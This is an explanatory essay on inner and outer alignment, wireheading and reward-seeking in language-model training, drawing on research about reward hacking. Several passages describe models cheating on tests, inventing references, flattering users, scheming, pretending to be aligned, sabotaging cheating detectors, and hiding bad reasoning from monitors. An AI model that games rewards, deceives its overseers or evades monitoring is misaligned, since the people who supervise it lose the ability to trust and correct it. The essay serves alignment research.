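Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a reason to want more than feedback on behaviour. They consider an AI that answers questions about things its developers can't observe. In their example, the AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rain and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers want the AI to report what it believes, but an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct will get the same rewards as long as the evaluators are right.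 Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce the honest AI anyway.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (Leong, 2024) traces part of the confusion to AI systems with narrow tasks. Suppose an AI is rewarded for correct answers, and it kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. A reward function that covered everything people care about would have penalized kidnapping, so this looks like an outer alignment failure. But "reward correct answers" also seems a good reward function for answering questions, in which case the fault lies in how the AI generalized, and the failure is inner. Leong proposes stating in advance which problems the reward function has to prevent and which ones the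 rest of training does. This sensible proposal would have settled Shah's quiz.

A reply to Leong separates two uses of the terms. They can name threats, meaning ways an AI could come to cause a catastrophe, or two requirements in one kind of safety plan. A threat doesn't need a matching solution. For example, developers might restrict and monitor an AI closely enough that it could do little harm even if it had the wrong goals.

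Outer alignment is a weaker requirement in this reply than in Hubinger's definition. The rewards only have to lead to good outcomes when the AI in question maximizes them as well as its actual abilities and opportunities allow. A reward function with a loophole that only a far more capable system could find would fail Hubinger's test but pass this one. However, designers would have to check the requirement again for every more capable AI they train.

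## Agents that want reward, and the limits of splitting the problem

An agent whose value function predicts reward perfectly would probably take control of its own reward signal (*wireheading*), even though it seems to be a success for inner alignment.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each day of useful research. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, working forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The reward is a number on a computer, and the agent could learn to break into that computer and set the number to 1,000 every day. This would give a return of 100,000, minus a little for the time the break-in takes.

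An accurate value function rates the break-in about a thousand times higher than honest work, so the agent breaks in. Now suppose the agent has only ever received reward for research, and its value function rates the break-in at 20. The agent keeps working, as its designers want, but its estimate is 99,980 too low. Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* that "inner misalignment" means this kind of error, so by his definitions the agent either wireheads or is inner misaligned.

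His solution is to set the two terms aside and judge each update, as in the lying example, by whether it brings the agent's estimates closer to what the designer intended. By that standard, an update that makes a secret break-in more attractive is bad, even though it increases inner alignment. This is sensible advice, but it means designers can no longer assume that more inner alignment is always better. They also have to find and block accurate updates like this one, which ordinary learning algorithms don't do.

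### Three meanings of "the objective"

The search framing has no verdict on the wireheading agent until someone specifies the base objective. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, complains that people use "loss function" (the score that gradient descent tries to lower) for several things at once. They may mean the physical machinery that produces the score, the mathematical rule, or the goal that the rule supposedly represents. The same three meanings exist for reward. If the research agent is a mesa-optimizer that wants a high number, they give these results:

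| Base objective | Return from research | Return from break-in | Failure when the agent breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule: 1 for each day of useful work | 100 | 0 | Inner |
| The number that reaches the learning algorithm | 100 | 100,000 | Outer |
| What the rule was meant to track | 100 | 0 | Inner |

The last reading is the least useful because it makes the base objective identical to the designers' intention, so no reward function could be outer misaligned.

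The choice between the other two is harder. Gradient descent responds to the number it receives, so if the agent broke in during training, the false reward would strengthen whatever led to the break-in. That favours the second reading, since the base objective is supposed to be the criterion used for selection. But most programmers would say they had specified the rule and the agent had broken the equipment. If the agent never had a chance to break in during training, the rule and the number always agreed, so we can't tell from the training data which one it learned to want.

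Byrnes's dilemma also relies on the second reading. If "reward" means the rule, an accurate value function rates the break-in at 0 and the dilemma disappears. But an agent that learns from temporal-difference errors computes them from the number, so the dilemma remains in practice.

### Pointing at the reward or at the designer

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *corrigible alignment* for a mesa-optimizer that has a pointer to the base objective rather than a copy of it. Its goal is roughly "whatever I am being trained to do", and it uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is.

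In 2020, Byrnes asked what corrigible alignment would look like in a person. In his theory of the brain, the evolved circuits that send reward signals are mostly in the subcortex. A corrigibly aligned person would want whatever those circuits were meant to reward, and he suggested that hedonism might be the closest thing to this.

Byrnes didn't want AI systems to be hedonistic, meaning motivated by reward itself. Making an AI hedonistic would solve the inner problem, but the AI would have every reason to game its rewards, so the outer problem would become much worse. Designers might be able to add a specific aversion to self-modification, but Byrnes was "awfully skeptical" that this was a good place to start. He preferred to steer the system towards wanting to carry out the programmer's intentions.

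Thomas Kwa replied that if a model's goal points to something outside itself, that need not be the thing immediately behind the reward. Evolution produced humans, humans set up gradient descent, and gradient descent produces the model, so the goal could point to evolution, humans, or gradient descent. Kwa saw wireheading as a special case of failing to steer an agent.

Kwa is right that nothing in the idea of a pointer leads to hedonism, but it is hard to get the pointer to aim at the designer. Accurate rewards fit "do what the programmer wants" and "make the number go up" equally well, and mistaken rewards fit the second goal better. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, since an AI can understand what its designers meant without adopting it as a goal. Byrnes illustrates this with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. If aliens proved that they created us and meant us to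 eat our children, we would understand them perfectly but still refuse.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that nobody has a coherent standard for the target, "what the programmers want", when the programmers are not idealized agents with consistent wishes. Byrnes said he struggled with that too, and suggested a question-answering system with no motive to lie or escape as a possible starting point.

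The agent that Byrnes prefers does badly on the formal definitions. If the reward function contains a mistake, which is an outer gap, an agent that wants what the programmer intended will disagree with the reward function at that point. This creates an inner gap that cancels the outer one. A hedonistic agent with the same reward function is much more dangerous, even though it has only the outer gap.

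### Reward as a chisel

Turner's first argument is that an agent trained with reward needn't want reward at all. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action is

change in θ = η × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, η for the step size and G for the return. The last term is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. The return only sets how far to move in that direction, or makes the step go backwards if it is negative. The network needn't receive G as an input or contain any concept of it.

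Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat strengthens whatever in the dog led to that movement, but it doesn't describe what the trainer ultimately wants. Turner would ask what habits and concerns a given reward will build in a particular agent at a particular stage of training.

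He concludes that designers should concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, when supervision is also easier. Once an AI is superintelligent, the quality of their reward function no longer matters, because an AI that didn't want further updates could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, and one that did want them could supply its own rewards.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to trigger his brain's reward circuits. Turner thinks past rewards built up the soldier's loyalty to his friends, and that this loyalty now guides him directly. On this view, altruism and love of family are inner alignment failures, because they don't match the reward system that produced them. Designers who insist on eliminating such failures would rule out the only process known to have produced human values.

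That is a good argument against assuming that reward becomes the goal, but it gives less reassurance about what an agent will do once it can reach the button. Turner retells a 1986 medical case of a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain and found that the stimulation was also intensely pleasurable. Over the next two years she ignored her husband and children, often spent whole days pressing the button, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Turner cites the case to show that human reward circuitry would be a terrible thing to optimize. It also shows that someone with ordinary human values can come to pursue the signal after experiencing it. This is only one case, and pleasure may not be the same as reward in the brain.

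The argument is also weaker for some designs. A policy trained by the formula above has no part dedicated to predicting reward, while the planners that Byrnes describes have one and use it to choose plans. These planners may still never learn to value the signal itself, for example if they never try tampering, but temporal-difference learning pushes them toward valuing it each time they get evidence about it.

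Language models raise a further difficulty because they have been trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts such as "the grader will probably check this" can occur from the start, so training can strengthen them. A child, by contrast, comes to love people and animals long before learning that the brain has a reward system, so early rewards can't strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to make it a system's main motive.

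### One hard problem into two

The second argument concerns a plan for building safe AI that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, described on AXRP. The plan is to find an objective that captures what humans want well enough, then build a system that has internalized that objective and isn't optimizing for anything else. Turner thinks both steps are harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary.

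His example for the first step is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its designers can't specify "diamonds" directly, so they rate each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from it. An AI that cares only about this rating will prefer a plan that fools the evaluator over one that produces diamonds, if the first gets a higher rating.

The danger grows with the number of plans the AI can consider. Suppose the evaluator is wildly wrong about one plan in a million. An AI that considers 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of these errors, while an AI that considers ten million is almost certain to find one. An AI that looks for errors needs far fewer tries. Turner is 95% confident that any such evaluation of real-world plans will have errors like this. He adds that researchers have failed to find a safe objective even for copying a single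 strawberry and then doing nothing else.

The second step requires an agent that cares about only one thing. Turner expects AI systems to care about many things, as people do. He thinks this makes safety easier in one respect, because an AI needn't have exactly the right values. If human welfare is one of several things it cares about, it may compromise between them, much as someone who wants both apples and bananas can buy both on one trip. But he allows for a threshold below which its concern for people would be too weak to help them.

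Turner imagines an opponent who replies that some objectives are harder to game than others, so designers can make progress without a perfect one. He answers that strong optimization will exploit the remaining flaws. That follows if the AI cares only about the evaluation, but he also argues that real AIs won't be like that. For an AI with mixed motives, a better evaluation may well help enough to matter.

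Turner also concedes that, other things being equal, designers should reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour. In chess, he would reward winning and not worry about how each reward shapes the system. So his view leaves room for a modest kind of outer alignment, in which designers check that they aren't rewarding things they don't want. He rejects the stronger demand that a reward function stay safe however hard an AI optimizes it.

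The alternative, using reward as a chisel to shape motives, requires designers to know which rewards produce which motives, and nobody has a precise theory of that. Turner agreed, and said in 2022 that he would become more pessimistic if about a year went by without confirmed results that depended on his view. Rohin Shah's comparison is perhaps the fairest. He likens the idea that training yields agents that get high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and Turner's account to quantum mechanics, which describes the underlying process more faithfully but is harder to reason with.

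### When training favours an agent that wants reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives training will produce. They treat motives as competitors and ask which ones lead to actions that get those same motives selected. The relevant events form a chain:

action → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → long-term power

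Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of motive that could do about equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want something in the middle of the chain for its own sake, such as reward or influence in deployment.
- *Schemers* want something further along, such as power, and seek reward in order to survive training.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass, that together earn high reward.

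All three behave almost identically in training if they are good enough at getting reward, so training can't select between them on reward alone. Mallen expects simplicity to favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a collection of narrow ones. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs an extra step of reasoning from power back to reward. If that step never changes what the system does in training, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

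A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports part of this. It suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training.

A simpler calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent trains in N environments. In each one, it can succeed through a habit that works only there or through reward-seeking, which is thinking about what will earn reward and works everywhere. Each habit starts with a strength of 1, and reward-seeking starts at 0.001. Every visit to an environment adds 0.1 to the total strength, split between that environment's habit and reward-seeking in proportion to their current strengths. Reward-seeking gains from every visit, but each habit gains only from visits to its own environment. By the time each habit has grown from 1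 to s, reward-seeking has grown to about 0.001 × sᴺ.

| Environments | Visits to each before reward-seeking catches up |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 15,000 |
| 3 | About 410 |
| 5 | About 57 |
| 10 | About 14 |

The calculation assumes that the habits have nothing in common, which exaggerates the effect. It also includes only one general strategy, reward-seeking, although "do what the user asked" works in many environments too. If that strategy starts ten times stronger than reward-seeking and gets the same rewards, it stays ten times stronger throughout. Reward-seeking gains on it only where the reward function rewards something the user didn't ask for. So a flawed reward function can both teach particular bad habits and give an advantage to agents that care about reward in general.

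Some evidence from a large model supports the prediction that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When they changed those beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3, versions from later in the same training run tended to respond more strongly. Their definition covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal, so the result doesn't show which motive the models had.

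Wanting reward can mean several things. The usual reward-seeker wants reward in the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* contrasts this with wanting reward for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. Redwood Research adds an agent that cares only about the return credited to its current action, and one that wants to keep its influence over the deployed system even if it gets less reward as a result. The choice between step, return and whole training criterion, which looked like a technicality for labeling failures, here distinguishes agents with different goals.

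The two definitions handle these agents badly. An agent that wants the number used in training counts as inner aligned if inner alignment is defined relative to that number. An agent that wants influence doesn't, because it would sometimes sacrifice reward. Yet the reward-seeker may be easier to catch. Mallen suggests an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in a sealed environment. An agent that wants only current reward should set its reward to the maximum if it believes the offer, while one that wants to stay in use has reason to behave well.

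If developers train against the behaviour they caught, they may get an agent that merely distrusts the offer, or one that seeks influence instead of reward. The training can therefore replace an inner-aligned agent with an inner-misaligned one that is harder to detect. Competition makes developers more likely to train this way, because their other choices are to deploy a visibly misaligned model or fall behind.

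The behavioral selection model is a better guide to what training rewards than to what a reflective AI would eventually decide to want, because it leaves out influences on motives that could matter more than anything it includes. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says that an AI's own reflection might be the main cause of its motives. He also expects AI systems that communicate and remember to develop something like a culture, which would keep changing their motives after deployment.

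### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks that rewards based only on behaviour will always lead to badly misaligned AI once the AI is capable enough. His central reason is the lying example, in which a penalty for lies that the overseer catches teaches an agent to avoid getting caught. He mostly has brain-like AI in mind, but *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* extends the claim to future language models whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He thinks the only hope is to use rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts.

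Suppose a monitor reads the agent's plans as the agent forms them, and the reward function gives −1 whenever the agent intends to deceive someone. A lie that nobody would notice now gets −1, which narrows the outer gap by bringing the reward function closer to the designers' judgement. The same monitor also narrows the inner gap, because the penalty arrives while the agent is thinking about deceiving someone, before anyone has caught it. Learning is therefore more likely to lower the value the agent assigns to deception than the value it assigns to getting caught.

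Using a monitor to read the agent's thoughts also complicates Byrnes's table of failures, which classifies a high reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons as an inner failure. With a monitor, that reward is an error in the reward function, so the failure is outer. If the monitor misreads a thought because the agent's concepts have changed, the fault lies partly in the reward and partly in what the agent has learned, so neither label fits well.

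Thought-based rewards could help with wireheading too. Byrnes noted in 2020 that responding to what an AI imagines, as well as to what it does, might make it easier to steer. People can avoid an addictive drug because the craving comes only after the first dose. Similarly, a monitor could penalize the plan to break into the reward computer when the agent first considered it, before the agent had experienced the higher reward.

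The best-known objection, from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, is that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that the detector can't recognize. Suppose an agent has 100 deceptive thoughts a day and the detector catches 90. Training eliminates 60 of those and turns the other 30 into forms that the detector misses. The detector's count falls from 90 to 0 while the true count falls from 100 to 40, so the agent deceives less, but its designers can no longer tell when it does.

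Byrnes cites this objection and agrees that many plans of this kind will fail. He thinks curiosity rewards, for example, make safety worse. But he sees promising directions, partly because he thinks human social instincts work through rewards of this kind and at least some people end up with good values. The human case suggests that such rewards can work in one kind of mind, but it doesn't show that a monitor built by programmers would keep working when an AI much more capable than they are is trained against it.

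Developers could keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for checking. In the example, this monitor might still find some of the 40. It helps only if developers resist the temptation to keep adjusting the training until the second monitor also finds none. Mallen describes the same temptation with honest tests.

### Sorting failures without solving them separately

Byrnes calls the division into outer and inner alignment an excellent starting point, but he doesn't expect it to lead to two unrelated solutions. He wants researchers to look for tools that help with both problems, above all *interpretability*, methods for reading what goes on inside a network. He also endorses the title of Turner's essay. He and Turner therefore largely agree about solutions and mostly disagree about whether the terms are worth keeping. Turner finds he thinks more clearly without them, except in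 simple cases such as chess.

Christiano doesn't think anyone can generally look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. He mostly uses the terms for the two-step plan. Shah, as the previous section described, would organize a safety plan around similar ideas but wouldn't use them to label every failure.

Hubinger and colleagues did not claim in 2019 that every developer had to solve both problems, because developers who could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising wouldn't need to solve the inner one. Hubinger later proposed *training stories*, in which developers describe the kind of model they hope to get and explain why their training should produce it. "A model that optimizes the reward function" is one of several possible goals for such a story. Turner likes this format, and it is probably the best common ground, because it makes developers say what they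 want inside the model before they argue about the reward.

Sorting failures into inner and outer can still be useful when the two kinds have no separate solutions. The two CoinRun teams had identical agents, but only one team needed to rewrite its reward function. An interpretability tool might have shown both teams that their agents were heading for the wall, but they would still have needed to know which part to repair.

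Sorting failures into inner and outer is least useful for an agent that wants the reward number itself. If the agent's goal is compared with that number, its failure counts as outer, which suggests writing a better reward rule. But a better rule changes such an agent's behaviour only while the agent can't alter the number directly.

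## Inner and outer alignment in the training of language models

Developers train a language model in stages and score it differently in each. All the stages shape the finished model, so there is no single reward function to compare with the model's goals. Brown and Young list the usual stages as self-supervised pre-training on text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

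### Predicting text

During pre-training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is

−log p(the token that came next)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

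Nothing in this stage collects rewards, and there is no value function, so Byrnes's definitions have nothing to compare. The search framing seems to fit better, since gradient descent is a base optimizer and the loss is its criterion. But it is surprisingly hard to say what the base objective of GPT-3 was. It could have been:

- a low loss on the text in the training set;
- a low loss on text of the same kinds, including pages that nobody has written yet;
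- a low loss on whatever people type into the model.

If a model is judged only on its training set, it can succeed by memorizing that set. Judging it on unwritten pages of the same kinds as well avoids this, but few web pages look like a user's request to a chatbot. Including everything people type covers those requests, but computing the loss requires comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. If a user asks for a poem about her cat, nobody has written the poem, so there is no correct continuation to compare with.

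A reward for reaching doors is defined even in a maze the agent has never seen, but the prediction loss is undefined for a new prompt. Hubinger's 2020 answer, that the model must give the best output on every input it ever receives, therefore doesn't settle the question for GPT-3.

Hubinger considers pre-training the least worrying stage of training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he puts the chance that larger-scale pre-training causes catastrophic misalignment by itself at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. He argues that training on a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has stayed true as models have grown.

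### A reward model fitted to judgements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a *reward model*, usually another language model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 points, it predicts 88%. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score well. In a common variant, an AI system makes the comparisons instead of people.

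The reward model adds a link to the chain between what designers want and what they get:

intention → judgements → reward model → what the language model tries to do

*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how this link can fail even if the judgements are perfect and the system contains no misaligned optimizer. Judging every answer during training would cost too much, so developers fit a reward model to judgements of a sample of answers. The reward model makes mistakes on answers unlike those in the sample, and the language model may learn to exploit these mistakes.

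Suppose that in every pair of answers the raters compared, the one with references was more accurate. The reward model might learn to give higher scores to answers with references, and the language model might then learn to invent them. A rater who checked would reject the invented references, but raters never see most of the answers.

If the reward model is the reference point, this is an outer failure, because the reward model gives a high score to a bad answer. If the rater's judgement is the reference point, the reward model is more like a critic, since it estimates the reward somebody else would give. Its mistake is then an inner failure. The search framing has a similar ambiguity. Fitting the reward model is also a search, and confusing references with accuracy is the same kind of mistake as confusing doors with red things. The search for a good language model then uses the flawed reward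 model as its objective. Calling the failure outer is more practical, because it points developers to the reward model, which they can repair.

### A model that seeks what reward models like

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit mistakes in reward models. They wrote documents describing 52 made-up biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on these documents as if they were ordinary text. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and it also exploited the five they had held back.

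Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified it, using methods that included examining the model's internal activity, attacking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

For the 47 biases, training directly encouraged the unwanted behaviour, so the failure is outer in both framings. For the other five, the model had received no such reward. Byrnes's value function learns from rewards, but this model learned from documents that reward models give certain things high scores, and it acted on that belief. If the documents had been true, its belief about the reward would have been correct and the failure would again have been outer. Because they were false, the failure is inner.

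Hubinger sees a hopeful side to this result. If developers described every trait they wanted and then trained only the ones that are easy to check, the model might acquire the rest too.

### What the divergence penalty asks for

When developers train against a reward model, they usually don't let the language model chase the highest score without limit. They maximize

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π gives answers that π₀ would rarely have given. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀.

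*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the exact solution to this problem:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible answers to a prompt. The designers want the correct one, but the reward model overrates flattery:

| | Correct answer | Flattering answer | Rambling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
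| Reward | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Starting model | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Best model, β = 1 | 89.4% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Best model, β = 0.5 | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| Best model, β = 0.2 | 0.4% | 99.6% | Almost 0% |
| Best model, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A model that maximized reward would always flatter. With β = 1, the best model for the full objective flatters about one time in fourteen, which is better for the designers. The penalty limits the effect of the reward model's error, but only because the starting model rarely flattered.

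With β = 1, a perfectly trained model rambles 3.3% of the time. Whether this counts as an alignment failure depends on the reference point. If the base objective includes the penalty, the rambling is an outer failure, because the model optimizes that objective perfectly. Under a definition that compares the reward function with the model's goals, it is neither an outer nor an inner failure, because the reward function correctly gives rambling the lowest score and the model need not have any goal that favours it.

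The formula also implies that if two answers get the same reward, the best model gives them in the same proportion as the starting model did. Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to give an honest answer as a dishonest one with the same reward. For any positive β, the best model is then also nine times as likely to give the honest answer.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this effect without the formula. Byrnes divides a pre-trained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would give way to treachery if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Human feedback mostly removes the last group. It can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same, so both grow by the same factor. A divergence penalty therefore makes the starting model part of the training target, including whatever tendencies pre-training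 left in it.

The penalty can also change how a model misbehaves. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model, on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. It learned to cheat both without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.02), but with the penalty its written reasoning more often gave the false appearance of solving the problem properly. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages open plans to cheat, because they are unlike anything the starting model would write, while the reward depends only on the tests. The reward function alone would have given no reason to expect this pretence.

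### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a known correct answer or runs a set of tests. This removes the reward model's mistakes, but the program may have its own.

A popular method for this stage, GRPO, also removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight pass the tests, the average is 0.25. The passing answers then count as 0.75 better than expected and the failing ones as 0.25 worse, although most versions rescale these numbers. If all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A language model trained this way has no learned value function even during training, so Byrnes's definition of inner alignment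 applies only in his looser wording from 2020, "what the system is trying to do".

Even when a task is checkable, the check can be wrong. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training environments before the run, but that the real test came when increasingly capable systems tried to maximize reward. During the run, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some environments leaked the answer, and others contained broken tasks, including 982 in one set that lacked programs they needed.

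*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar problem with tasks where a model must fix software bugs. Sometimes the model found a published fix instead of working it out from the bug report, and the tests passed either way. The developers built a separate agent to look for such loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

Byrnes would call a leaked answer an outer alignment failure. In the search framing, the classification depends, as with wireheading, on whether the base objective is the reward the environment actually gave or the rule it was meant to apply.

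The reward also isn't the only thing that determines whether a model learns to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a very small amount of cheating in the fine-tuning examples was enough to make otherwise robust models cheat during later reinforcement learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that the more fundamental cause of cheating is updates drifting away from the direction in which the model was learning the real task, and restricts updates to trusted directions. This may well help, but drifting towards a loophole raises the score only if the reward function rewards exploiting it, so a flawed reward is still part of the cause.

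### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

Training with a flawless reward can also make a model cheat more. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as an exception, which the researchers counted as cheating.

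The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest partly by hand, and kept 146 honest ones. Finally, they removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on these answers, including the written reasoning before each one.

The trained model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as much as a model trained only on cheating answers with the instruction left in. Training on the honest answers with the instruction left in reduced cheating, as expected.

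The reasoning seems to explain most of this. All 146 answers were honest, but half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. The model learned to think about the tests without being told to, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

Results for other models were more mixed. Training on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the instruction still led to more cheating than keeping it did.

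This is an inner failure in Byrnes's table, since the model did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded. But Azarbal and colleagues say it isn't goal misgeneralization, a term Byrnes uses almost synonymously with inner misalignment, because the training and test problems came from the same source.

Under the search framing, whether the failure is inner or outer depends on what we take training to have selected for. If training selected for honest answers, the model lacks objective robustness, and the failure is inner only if the model runs an internal search. If training selected for the whole text, including the reasoning, the objective itself favored suspicious reasoning and the failure is largely outer. The second reading is closer to what gradient descent did, because the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in the example.

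Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, regards it as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. One reader objected that the experiment supports only a narrower claim, that training strengthened reasoning written out in the text. The reader argued that training needn't strengthen the hidden computation that produced an answer, because gradient descent makes the same tokens more likely by whatever change is easiest. Training on the answers alone would help distinguish the two claims, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable test.

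The experiment covers one kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. But the experiment shows that developers can grade every answer correctly and still make the model worse.

### The same rewards under a different prompt

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a pre-trained model at Anthropic about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in documents or in its prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training environments where this cheating was possible.

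The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the code 12% of the time.

They found that preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and that more varied safety training helped. The most informative remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

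The two sets of models cheated on the same tasks for the same rewards. The usual explanation is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so cheating against instructions strengthens a model's general tendency to behave badly, whereas a model that cheats with permission is doing what it was told.

The cheating is an outer failure, since the environments rewarded it. The wider misbehaviour is harder to classify. It is also an outer failure under Byrnes's table, because training gave a high reward for the wrong thing, and correcting the rewards did stop it. But the new prompt also largely stopped it without changing any reward, which suggests that the problem lay in how the model generalizes. Ngo's rule classifies a failure by its main cause, which is hard to identify here because either change would have been enough. In the search framing, the sabotage is at least a failure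 of objective robustness, though nobody has shown whether an internal search produced it.

Inoculation prompting also works in supervised training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe it as changing the instructions to match the oversight, whereas developers normally change the oversight to match the task. This closes the outer gap because, if the prompt asks for a program that only needs to pass the visible test, a program that only passes that test is what the prompt's writer wanted.

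One of their four experiments closely resembles the red-door maze. They trained a model to rate how positive restaurant reviews were, from 0 to 4. Every review in the training data that mentioned the restaurant's ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The ratings were correct, but a model could get them partly right just by looking for mentions of ambience. After ordinary training, the model was much less accurate on test reviews where the pattern was reversed. Adding an instruction during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the lost accuracy. The instruction seems to have made it unnecessary for the model to learn the shortcut as a habit of its own.

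The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

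Telling a model the same thing in documents may not work. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then praised cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers. The researchers next trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with wrong tests. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents, so the documents had increased misalignment. When an inoculation prompt was used instead, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

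However, documents could create a new association. After the model was given documents stating that cheats tend to judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made it reason about ethics in that way. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed in the main experiment because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned in pre-training.

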